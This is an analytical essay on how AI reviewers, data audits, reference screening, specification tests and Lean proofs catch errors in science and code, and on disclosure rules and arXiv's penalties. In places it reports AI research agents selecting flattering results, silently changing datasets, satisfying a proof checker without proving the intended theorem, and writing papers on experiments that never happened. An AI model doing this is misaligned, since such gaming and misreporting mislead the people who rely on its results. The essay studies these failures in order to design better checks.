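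In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers could read the supplementary files and any submitted code, search the web, and make up to five points per paper. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI points correct, compared with 92.3% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the correct AI points were more often significant. For the best AI reviewer, based on GPT-5.2, 60.0% of points were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human. The five-point limit may have helped by giving the AI reviewers a reason to leave out minor complaints.

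About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct, so adding an AI reviewer would have given the editor new information. Replacing the human reviewers would have lost many of their points, because the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of them and missed about 41% of even those the scientists rated best. These figures don't measure the share of faults that reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contained.

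AAAI, another large AI conference, added AI reviews without removing any human ones. In the 2026 round, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review with no score, for less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

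Among the reviewers and chairs who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. That could still be a lot of changes if they were right. But every paper got an AI review, so there is no comparison group, and we can't tell whether the AI reviews led the conference to accept fewer flawed papers.

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 planted flaws. It found 64% of them, while a model that was just asked for a review found 43%. The system did best on technical correctness, at 76%, and worst on flaws in how a paper presents its significance, at 45%. An LLM planted the flaws, so the test may leave out mistakes that an LLM would be unlikely to plant.

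### Hunting for bugs in code

AI reviewers can be tested on real bugs instead of planted errors, because a project's history shows what people later had to fix. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 pull requests with known bugs from 98 open-source projects, without telling them that anything was wrong. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. An agent using Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

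The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure is better evidence of whether AI can make the check stricter, since those bugs had already got past whatever review the project carried out. Some of the later fixes may have been in the models' training data. On private code from one large company, which could not have been in that data, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can recognise only by knowing the rest of the project.

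In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) also measured false alarms. An LLM wrote short Python functions that passed a set of visible tests, and hidden tests then showed which were faulty. A model from a different company read each function several times without seeing the hidden tests, and flagged it if it judged a problem serious enough to block the code. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions. Over eight readings, 30.0% of the faulty functions were flagged at least once, but so were 16.0% of the correct ones.

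Suppose that 100 of 1,000 functions are faulty. The eight readings would flag 30 of the faulty functions and 144 of the 900 correct ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. The low catch rate is partly due to the test itself. Two AI raters judged that the written instructions left the intended behavior unclear for 44 of the 57 faulty functions that the first three groups of auditors never flagged.

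A specific request helped the AI auditor, as checklists helped human reviewers. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of the 56 faulty functions in a single reading, up from 10. The added sentence may also have caused more false alarms, but the sample was too small to be sure.

### What people do with the comments

These benchmarks test AI on its own, while most venues would give its comments to a person. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. They did some reviews alone and started others from comments by GPT-4, then a leading model. For the rest, they received a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

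Developers who were given a GPT-4 review of the code kept 89% of the points it raised. They reported more minor faults than developers who worked alone, but they didn't report a greater number of severe ones. They saved no time because they had to check each comment against the code. They also concentrated on the lines the review mentioned and searched less elsewhere.

Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and would presumably point to more of the severe faults. But the narrowing of attention is a human habit that also appeared when the list was complete, so better models may not remove it. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 70% of severe faults and a developer working alone finds 40%. If the developer searched as hard as before and found 40% of the faults the AI missed, the two together would find 82%. If reading the AI's comments cut that 40% to 10%, they would find 73%, barely more than the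 AI alone. One remedy would be to have the person review first and see the AI's comments afterwards.

Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start to one that answered questions on demand. The preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. It doesn't show which tool helped them find more faults.

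### When similar models write and review

A second reviewer adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first, or as the author. The study of *Nature*-family papers compared pairs of points, one from each of two reviewers. Both points made the same criticism of the same thing in 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers, against 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, with roughly four points each against nine in the human reviews. Two shared points make up one in eight of the possible pairs when each review has four points, but only one in 40 when each has nine. AI reviews still overlapped more after allowing for length, since the percentages imply that two AI reviews shared about three of their four points and two human reviews about a quarter of their nine.

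Litvak's results also suggest that AI systems tend to miss the same errors. If his 11 configurations had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, yet they all missed seven out of 100. Some of those errors may be hard for anyone to find, and several configurations used the same model with different settings. Pooling their findings still helped a great deal, so the overlap is far from complete.

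Dong tested more directly whether a model is worse at reviewing code written by a model from its own company. This table compares auditors from the same company as the model that wrote the functions with auditors from a different company, each with eight readings.

| Auditor | What counts as a flag | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different company | A blocking problem | 30.0% | 16.0% |
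| Same company | A blocking problem | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Different company | Any comment | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Same company | Any comment | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The same-company auditor blocked faulty and correct functions at almost the same rate under the first rule, but it separated them better than the other auditor under the second. It seems to have commented on many of the faulty functions without rating the problem as serious. The two auditors also ran with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared company. In another test, on scientific code, the model that had written the code flagged faulty steps at a rate 46.9 percentage points lower than the outside auditor's, but it also raised fewer false alarms.

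A related worry is that AI reviewers will favour AI writing, and Emi says an earlier study found that they do. At ICLR, papers with more AI text received lower scores on average. But that average combines human and AI reviews, so it doesn't show what the AI reviewers preferred. Comparing human and AI reviews of the same papers would be more informative.

### Should agents replace human code inspection?

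Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over the inspection of routine code changes. In his view, they can find defects, enforce a project's style and explain changes to the team at lower cost than people. He says people at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. He also thinks having people review agents' code won't work, since they can't keep up with the volume and they approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. The paper presents no new data.

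His description of human review is often accurate. Most of the agent-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no recorded review. Where nobody else looks at the code, an agent reviewer can only add scrutiny, unless its approval makes people less careful. The results from Yang and colleagues also support him on finding defects, since an agent that catches nearly two-thirds of the bugs that earlier review missed is clearly useful. But the study did not include human reviews of the same pull requests, so it doesn't establish that agents are better than a person who takes time over the review.

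Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning that the same code would always get the same verdict. Dong's results contradict this, because eight readings of the same functions caught almost three times as many faults as one. A project that asks for a single agent review may get one that catches unusually many or unusually few faults.

Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may approve a change without mentioning its doubts, and that a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make. His main remedy is to require approval from several different models for each change. Dong's figures suggest how often this could reject correct code. Twenty readings by three groups of models flagged 48.2% of the faulty functions and 36.0% of the correct ones. If people had to sort out all those false alarms, the queue that Monperrus wants to abolish would return. Agents could sort out some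 of them by running the code, but the decision would then depend on the results of that run rather than the number of reviews.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. This fits the evidence that agents do worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depend on distant parts of a project. But risky changes are hard to recognize in advance. For example, the java-util fix that could make a search miss entries looked like a routine speed improvement.

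Some faults are also just as hard for an AI reader to see as for a human one. Discovering that the wavesurfer.js fix brought no speed-up, for example, required timing the program. Agents can time programs, but the best one in Yang and colleagues' study ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the others reading and searching. A project that wants a stricter check could require the agent to run the old and new versions and attach the results.

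## Which checks make errors surface?

Work other than software also leaves evidence a reviewer could test. Clinical trials have patient records and computer experiments have logs, but most venues don't ask for them. Where a venue has asked, or researchers have tested such a request in an experiment, we can see which errors the evidence exposed, how much work it took to examine and which errors still got through.

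### Patient records

By 2017 Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, was worried enough about false data to start analysing every randomised trial the journal received. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on 526 trials from the next three years. For 153 of them he had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement. He found false data in 67 of these (44%), but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%). He judged 40 of the 153 and 3 of the 373 to be fatally flawed, and called these trials zombies.

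A spreadsheet gives a checker many more numbers that have to fit together than a paper does. A paper typically reports about ten averages for the patients' characteristics at the start of a trial, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value to find repetition, looked for repeated sequences, compared final digits, and recalculated averages and statistical tests. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, he could see copied blocks after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. He had already edited the accompanying paper through five revisions, and the journal requested the spreadsheet only after publication.

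The gap between 44% and 2% is not all due to access to spreadsheets. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for a spreadsheet only if something looked suspicious, such as implausible averages or earlier false data from the same authors. He got 16 this way, and 8 contained false data. The journal then began to request spreadsheets routinely for trials from seven countries that submitted many papers, including China, Egypt and Japan. By subtraction, about 59 of the 137 spreadsheets from this later period (43%) contained false data, so the earlier selection of suspicious trials explains little of the 44%. But the trials without spreadsheets came largely from other countries, where false data may have been less common.

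Comparing trials from a single country avoids most of this problem. Carlisle found false data in 4 of the 47 trials from mainland China that arrived before the change, 8 of which had spreadsheets. He found false data in 23 of the 49 that arrived afterwards, nearly all of which had spreadsheets. If false data were equally common in both periods, about 22 of the earlier trials had some, and he missed about 18 of those. He may also have become more suspicious between the two periods. He knew who the authors were, and he says his classification of trials as zombies is a matter of opinion. "False" also includes impossible values and wrong calculations, which can be honest mistakes. *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials after working with their authors to correct what looked like minor, unintentional errors.

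People can have the data and still miss the problem. Carlisle overlooked repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision, when the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Checking is also slow. Some spreadsheets took him hours, and the one with the copied blocks took more than a day. He suggests that a journal could employ a part-time analyst. Part-time seems about right, since *Anaesthesia* received 212 trials in the last 13 months of the study, and five hours on each would take about 19 hours a week.

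An author can also submit a rejected trial to another journal. At least 24 of the trials with false data later appeared in print, all but three in other journals.

Less demanding requirements did not identify the same trials. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 trials from the final year, including 35 that would have warranted retraction. Authors had preregistered 94% of these 35 trials in a public registry, and 93% of the rest. A standard risk-of-bias assessment rated 34% of the 35 as high risk, compared with 44% of trials with milder problems. Preregistration can reveal that authors changed their main outcome, but people can also register a trial and invent its patients.

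All 35 trials had spreadsheets, partly because the spreadsheets were the main way to find the faults. Nobody knows how many of the 71 trials without spreadsheets were just as bad. Readers of the published papers would have had trouble finding out, since 84% of the manuscripts did not offer the data even on request.

### The experiments a paper leaves out

In a computer experiment, the code and the log of every run are the equivalent of the patient records. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested whether access to the code and logs exposes faults in research by two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape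 in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which rows are accepted, test it and write a paper.

Luo and colleagues looked for four faults.

| Fault | Test | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of known difficulty and ask for four | Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones if it could see the best earlier scores. |
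| Data leakage (using test answers during development) | Make 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so that honest accuracy has a known ceiling | Neither clearly used the test answers, but both sometimes shrank or replaced the dataset without disclosing it. |
| Misusing metrics | Offer two equally valid measures that give different results | Neither clearly picked the flattering measure, but Agent Laboratory followed the order of the list and The AI Scientist v2 often used other measures. |
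| Selecting results after the fact | Reverse the test scores of five candidate results and leave their other scores alone | Both moved towards candidates with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor. |

The last fault shows why the paper isn't enough. Suppose a system tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the system writes up only a method that looks successful, its paper could be identical to one from a system that tried a single method and got the same result. The log would list the other 19. Similarly, a paper may name the full dataset when the code loads only part of it.

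Luo and colleagues then built an LLM auditor and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Half the projects contained a fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the version published in *PNAS* in October 2026, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The figures were 51.4% and 74.0% in an earlier preprint, which covered only the four faults in the table. The published version adds a fifth, undisclosed changes to the dataset.

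Luo and colleagues also report a score that combines catches and false alarms. If that score and the accuracy were both calculated across all the projects, they imply that the auditor caught about a third of the faults from the paper alone and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects. With logs and code, it caught nearly four-fifths and wrongly flagged about a sixth. If one project in ten at a real venue had a fault, nearly two-thirds of the auditor's flags would be wrong even with logs and code.

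The auditor also had an easier job than a journal's reviewers would. It had written rules describing each fault, and Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults themselves, including all the cases of data leakage and misused metrics. They don't present it as a general auditor. The two systems were prominent in 2025 and may not represent current ones. But readers can't see these faults in a paper that leaves out the evidence, such as a discarded run, however capable the system that wrote it.

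Human-led research has the same problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of *Nature*-family papers, one expert credited an AI reviewer with finding a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript alone.

Logs can be very long, and some come from proprietary systems, so Luo and colleagues recommend allowing for storage costs and commercial limits. They expect AI to do much of the reading. But an auditor that reads logs still makes a judgement, and it will miss whatever the system didn't record. Rerunning the code is a more decisive test of whether it produces the reported number.

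### Looking up every reference

In 2026 ICLR screened the references in its submissions for works that do not exist or have badly wrong details. The process had several steps:

1. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. The area chairs examined the references that the software flagged.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection process, checked all the flagged references again by hand. At least three people looked at each affected paper.
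4. The chairs desk rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference.
5. Authors could appeal if they thought the chairs had made a mistake.

The people were necessary because the software raised many false alarms. For example, it flagged real papers in other languages when authors citing them had translated the titles into English. Rejecting papers automatically would have punished some authors for providing a helpful translation.

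The chairs received 19,525 valid submissions and desk rejected 779 (4%) for all kinds of violations. They say hallucinated references partly explain why this share was higher than in past years, but they don't give a separate count for them. They also don't report how many flags were wrong or how many false references they missed, so the catch rate is unknown.

They handled AI-written text differently. They ran detectors on the submissions and told area chairs which had a high proportion of LLM text, but didn't treat this as proof of a fault, because an LLM can also improve a paper. A missing source is much better grounds for rejection, whether a person or an LLM wrote the sentence that cites it.

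### Tests that come from a specification

A specification describes what a program should do, and a precise one can be turned into tests. For the median function whose sorting step an LLM removed, one line of the specification might be "given 9, 1 and 5, return 5". Anyone who knows what a median is could write that line before seeing the code.

Zietsman (2026) compared tests of this kind with AI reviewers that saw only the code. Each of three small experiments used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and each reviewer read every function five times. The tests caught all 15 bugs. In the experiment with familiar programming mistakes, such as a search loop that stops too early, the AI reviewer also caught every bug.

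It did less well when the code broke a rule specific to a profession. In the second experiment, it caught three of the five bugs in every reading and a fourth in four readings out of five. It always missed the fifth, in which a function for estimating interest rates used a straight line where bond markets use a logarithmic formula. In all five readings, it raised a different concern and called the function correct.

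In the third experiment, four AI reviewers from different companies caught the bug in 57 of their 100 combined readings. All four missed a fault in a medical coding function every time. The fault involved the rule that the code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, can't be listed as the main diagnosis. Another function swapped the reserve flying times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated in all five of its readings that the swapped times were the official ones, while Gemini caught the mistake every time.

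The tests' perfect score means little, as Zietsman says, because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Zietsman also points out that these were not ordinary bugs from real projects. The AI reviewers were older than the best models now available. The first run of the second experiment is more informative, because the descriptions inside the code accidentally stated the professional rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove those descriptions to test review without a specification. Writing a rule down may therefore help even if a project never turns it into a test.

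Dong found something similar with scientific code. AI auditors read 81 faulty pieces of code sixteen times each. In one version of the experiment, 7 went undetected in all sixteen readings, and in the other, 19 did. Two raters judged that the written instructions did not specify the correct behaviour for most of these. Dong had identified the faulty code using the scientists' numerical tests, which did specify it. But tests can also be wrong or too weak. Some of the 20 auditor flags examined on code that had passed pointed to contradictions in the instructions or to tests that could not distinguish different outputs.

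Specifications used to take a lot of work to write, and Zietsman argues that AI has reduced that work. He cites a study at BMW in which software drafted test scenarios in under five minutes, and staff often reported saving a full working day per feature. Someone who knows the rules still has to check the draft. If the specification is wrong, code that passes every test will consistently do the wrong thing. Tests of this kind also tend to miss faults that depend on timing or a failing network, and they don't show whether the code will be easy to maintain.

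### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a complete check, because it accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. If a wrong sign breaks the argument, the proof fails, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an internal model, that report progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which lets a computer check a proof, but none of these three did. This is consistent with proof checkers catching such errors, but it is weak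 evidence, because only one error was involved and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, a proof checker will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. The statement is true because there are no such primes, so the proof shows nothing about squares. A mistaken definition can have a similar effect in a theorem hundreds of lines long, where it is much harder to see.

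Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, because an AI system may look for a way to satisfy the checker without proving the intended theorem. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release. Lean itself also had a soundness bug in 2026, which could let a false statement pass. The post still considers Lean code important evidence.

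Sometimes the mismatch is easy to find. In a Mastodon post quoting Xena, theHigherGeometer (2026) reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems. The main results may well be correct, but a reader who assumes that Lean has checked the main result of every paper with Lean code would be wrong about one time in eight.

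Formal proof used to be too laborious for most mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. That makes it much more realistic for a journal to ask for a checked proof, although a reviewer would still have to compare the formal statement with the published one.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a careless one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

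### Why these checks work

All these checks depend much less than ordinary review does on how well the submitter writes. Polishing a paper's text does not add a missing article to a journal's archive or remove copied rows from a spreadsheet. The submitter can still supply fake evidence, such as the court decisions ChatGPT invented in Mata, so a reviewer should prefer evidence that comes from an independent source or is hard to invent consistently. Carlisle caught people who had faked thousands of cells badly, but someone with better software might fake them well enough to pass.

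A check also has to be easy enough to apply to everything, or at least to a random sample. When Carlisle requested spreadsheets only on suspicion, he got them for 5% of trials. He could not have used a statistical screen of the published averages to decide where else to look, because 61 of the 73 trials with false data looked unremarkable on it. Looking up references takes far less work per paper, so ICLR could screen every submission with software and have its chairs spend their time only on what the software flagged. In court, an opponent who looks up the cited cases spares the judge that work.

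Finally, a failed check has to affect the decision. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some of the AI reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Requiring authors to upload code has a similar weakness if nobody runs it.

Checking every submission and penalizing errors also changes the submitter's incentives. By the earlier inequality, a submitter benefits from skipping a check if the effort it takes, k, is greater than the expected loss, e·d·L. Suppose it takes three hours to look up a paper's references, and 5% of unchecked papers have an invented one. If reviewers notice it 15% of the time and the author then spends an hour correcting it, an author who skips the check loses about half a minute on average (0.05 × 0.15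 × 1 hour). If a conference catches and rejects 90% of these papers, and a rejection sets the author back 200 hours, the average loss is nine hours. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how stricter enforcement can make the same three-hour check worth doing.

### Novelty and importance

These checks don't show whether work is new or important, and journals and funders care a great deal about both. Lean can verify a trivial theorem as easily as a famous one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described its release as "the beginning, not the completion".

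One earlier paper with the same result disproves a claim of novelty, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the claim, because earlier work may use different terms. No check can decisively prove or disprove a claim of importance, because importance depends on what people later do with the result and on what they value.

People may also be better than AI at recognising unusual ideas. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers favoured proposals that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o is an old model, so this may have changed. Liu and colleagues would keep expert judgement for conceptual work that no test can settle soon, rather than replace it with a score that only looks precise.

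Liu and colleagues also raise a more serious worry, that rewarding work that is easy to test could crowd out difficult questions that matter more. For example, a journal that required a machine-checked proof for every claim could publish very little historical research. One way to limit this is to judge importance and correctness at different times. In a Registered Report, a type of article that some journals offer, reviewers assess the question and methods before anyone knows the results, and the journal promises to publish the article if the researchers follow the plan. Liu and colleagues suggest having AI agents compare the finished paper with the plan and its artefacts (the data, code and other materials behind the results), while people judge significance and any reasonable departures from the plan. They also propose reserving some places for uncertain but technically credible projects.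 They have not tested this arrangement.

The objection is a good reason to use checks alongside reviewers rather than in place of them. Reviewers who don't have to look up references or follow every line of a proof have more time to think about whether the result matters. Their judgement of its importance is also more useful if the result is true.

### The requirements compared

The table includes two common requirements, preregistration and reporting checklists, that are useful for other purposes but are poor at exposing false data.

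| Requirement | What it can reveal | Evidence | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient data | Copied rows, impossible values, wrong calculations | False data in 44% of trials with spreadsheets and 2% of those without, partly because of which trials had them (Carlisle) | Often hours per trial, occasionally more than a day | Skilful fabrication |
| Logs and code | Discarded runs, undisclosed changes to data | An AI auditor was right 81.5% of the time, against 53.7% with the paper alone (Luo and colleagues) | Storage, plus software or people to read them | Anything the log leaves out |
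| Looking up every reference | Works that do not exist | Part of the reason for a higher desk-rejection rate in 2026, with no separate count (ICLR) | Software for every paper, and at least three people for each flagged one | Real works that don't support the claim |
| Tests from a specification | Code that breaks a stated rule | Caught all 15 planted bugs, but the author of the tests knew them (Zietsman) | An expert's time to write or check the rules | Rules that are wrong or that nobody wrote down |
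| Machine-checked proof | Any invalid step | For about 38 of 290 theorems, the code did not state the main result (theHigherGeometer, quoting Xena) | An AI subscription, and time to compare the statements | A formal statement that differs from the claim |
| Preregistration | Changes to the planned outcomes | Equally common among the worst trials and the rest (Bramley and colleagues) | A little of the author's time | Invented data |
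| Reporting checklist | Missing information | Users flagged far more gaps than usual review did, with more false alarms | A short training module and the reviewer's time | Complete but false reports |

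## Do disclosure rules, penalties and submission limits work?

A venue that can't obtain patient records or rerun code can still require submitters to disclose AI use, suspend them for sending unchecked work, limit how much they send, or ask for evidence that they understand their work. None of these rules tests the work, so they can improve what gets accepted only by reducing submissions to give reviewers more time for each, raising the chance that somebody catches an error (d in the earlier inequality), or raising what the submitter loses when one is caught (L).

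### Disclosure

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 highly cited journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. The paper also used word frequencies to estimate how much AI text the journals published. The estimated amount grew from 2023 onwards, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

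That result is weaker evidence against these policies than it seems, because nearly all of them allow AI and only require authors to disclose it. A better test is whether authors disclose it. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The share of papers with a disclosure rose to 0.43% by early 2025, but the estimated share of AI text was then about 40 times as high. This doesn't quite mean that one AI user in 40 discloses, since it compares a share of text with a share of papers. He and Bu also searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would have missed disclosures in cover letters or submission forms, where a few journals ask for them. Neither problem is likely to explain most of the gap.

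About 70% of journals had a policy, and those journals published about two-thirds of the disclosures. If they also published about 70% of the papers in the sample, authors were no more likely to disclose when a journal told them to. He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some of the papers may be older than the policy.

Authors have little to gain from disclosing AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that He and Bu suggest authors worry about how others will see them. An author who discloses may face a more suspicious reviewer, while one who doesn't will probably not be caught. Disclosure could even mislead reviewers if mostly conscientious authors disclose, because the papers that get extra scrutiny would be the ones whose authors most likely checked their work.

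Open-source projects have been slower to write rules. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular projects. Of these, 92 allowed AI-assisted contributions and 26 discouraged them. Hora and Robbes counted 60 that required disclosure, but the true number may be slightly lower because one of their examples, Electron, only encourages it. Several policies require disclosure of "significant" or "meaningful" AI use without defining those words.

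More usefully, 88 of the policies require a person to oversee the contribution, usually by reviewing it and taking responsibility for it. Under the policy for Ghostty, a terminal program, people shouldn't contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI. A maintainer can check this by asking a question or two. But Hora and Robbes studied what the policies require, not what happened afterwards. Raskin's study of labelled slop found that maintainers do cite such policies when they close pull requests, but a breach doesn't show that the code is faulty.

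### Why detecting AI text is not detecting errors

Since so few authors disclose, a venue might run a detector and reject papers that look AI-written. Suppose it receives 1,000 papers, 300 of them containing AI text, and 10% of the papers in each group have a serious error. Even with a perfect detector, the venue would reject 270 sound papers along with 30 flawed ones. Of the 700 that remain, 70 would be flawed, which is still 10%.

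The rule works better if AI-assisted papers are more likely to be flawed. If 20% of them have a serious error, rejecting them all lowers the flawed share from 13% to 10%, but also rejects 240 sound papers. The detector can't lower the share further, because the remaining errors are in papers that people wrote. Most of the trials in which Carlisle found copied rows and impossible values would also pass the detector, because he received them before ChatGPT existed.

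Real detectors also make systematic mistakes. He and Bu warn that their methods may mistake the formulaic prose of some technical fields, or patterns typical of non-native English speakers, for AI text. Their method estimates the share of AI text across many papers and can't show whether a particular manuscript contains any. It also can't distinguish using an LLM to polish English, which many journals allow, from using one to write the paper, which they might object to.

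Even a perfect detector would affect people writing in a second language the most. Barnett objected to the NIH's rule for this reason. AI text grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries than in papers from English-speaking ones. Detectors seem more defensible for deciding what to examine, as ICLR used them, if a person then looks for an actual fault.

### Suspending authors

In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. 404 Media quotes the reasoning that nothing else in such a paper can be trusted. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note that the data in a table are illustrative and the author should fill in the real numbers.

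An invented reference in an introduction is weak evidence about the paper's results. The note about the table is more serious, because it means the reported results may never have existed. But both show that nobody read the text carefully, and a moderator can spot either one without guessing who wrote the text. This makes the rule much fairer than one that relies on a detector's score.

CERN Courier (2026) describes how arXiv enforces the ban. Software identifies suspect papers, and readers can report any that get through. After the year, the author can request reinstatement. In some cases arXiv then accepts only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless somebody added them without their consent. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

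By the earlier inequality, a heavy penalty can make up for patchy enforcement. Suppose again that looking up a paper's references takes three hours and that 5% of unchecked papers have an invented one. If the only consequence is an hour spent on a correction, no catch rate makes the check worthwhile for an author who cares only about their own time. If the consequence is a ban that is as bad for the author as losing 500 hours, a catch rate of 12% is enough (0.05 × 0.12 × 500 = 3). But if better models reduce the share of papers with an invented reference to 1%, the required catch rate rises to 60%.

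Whether arXiv catches even 12% is unknown. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. Joint responsibility raises the total penalty for an error, since every author loses access, but authors may not check more if each assumes that another has already checked.

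An author can also avoid the ban by running the references through a checker and deleting the model's remarks, without verifying anything else. This at least gives readers real references. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that testing and installing tools is a bigger difficulty than a lack of them, because they soon become outdated as AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures.

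Nobody seems to have measured whether arXiv's ban deters anyone. The large audits of references cover papers from before May 2026, and conferences such as ICLR and ACL, which reject papers with invented references, have not shown that this made authors more careful. Researchers could compare how the rate of invented references changed after the announcement on arXiv and on servers with no ban. Better models should reduce the rate on all of them, so an extra fall on arXiv would suggest deterrence. It might also mean that careless authors had moved to another server, in which case the rate there would rise.

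### Two papers a month

The ban was one of several restrictions. According to Gault (2026), arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once. Rejected papers count towards the total.

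In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Moderators used to restrict unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

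A submission cap makes each slot more valuable. Without a cap, someone with ten drafts in a month can send them all, and a weak one does not displace anything. With a cap of two, a rejection uses up a slot that a better paper could have had, which adds to L. They also have less to check, since looking up the references in two papers takes six hours, compared with 30 for all ten. Someone who writes one paper a year has slots to spare, so the cap gives them no new reason to check it.

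A moderator also can't assume that the two papers an author chooses to submit are right. An author who expects a weak check will presumably send the two that look best, which may not be the two with the soundest results.

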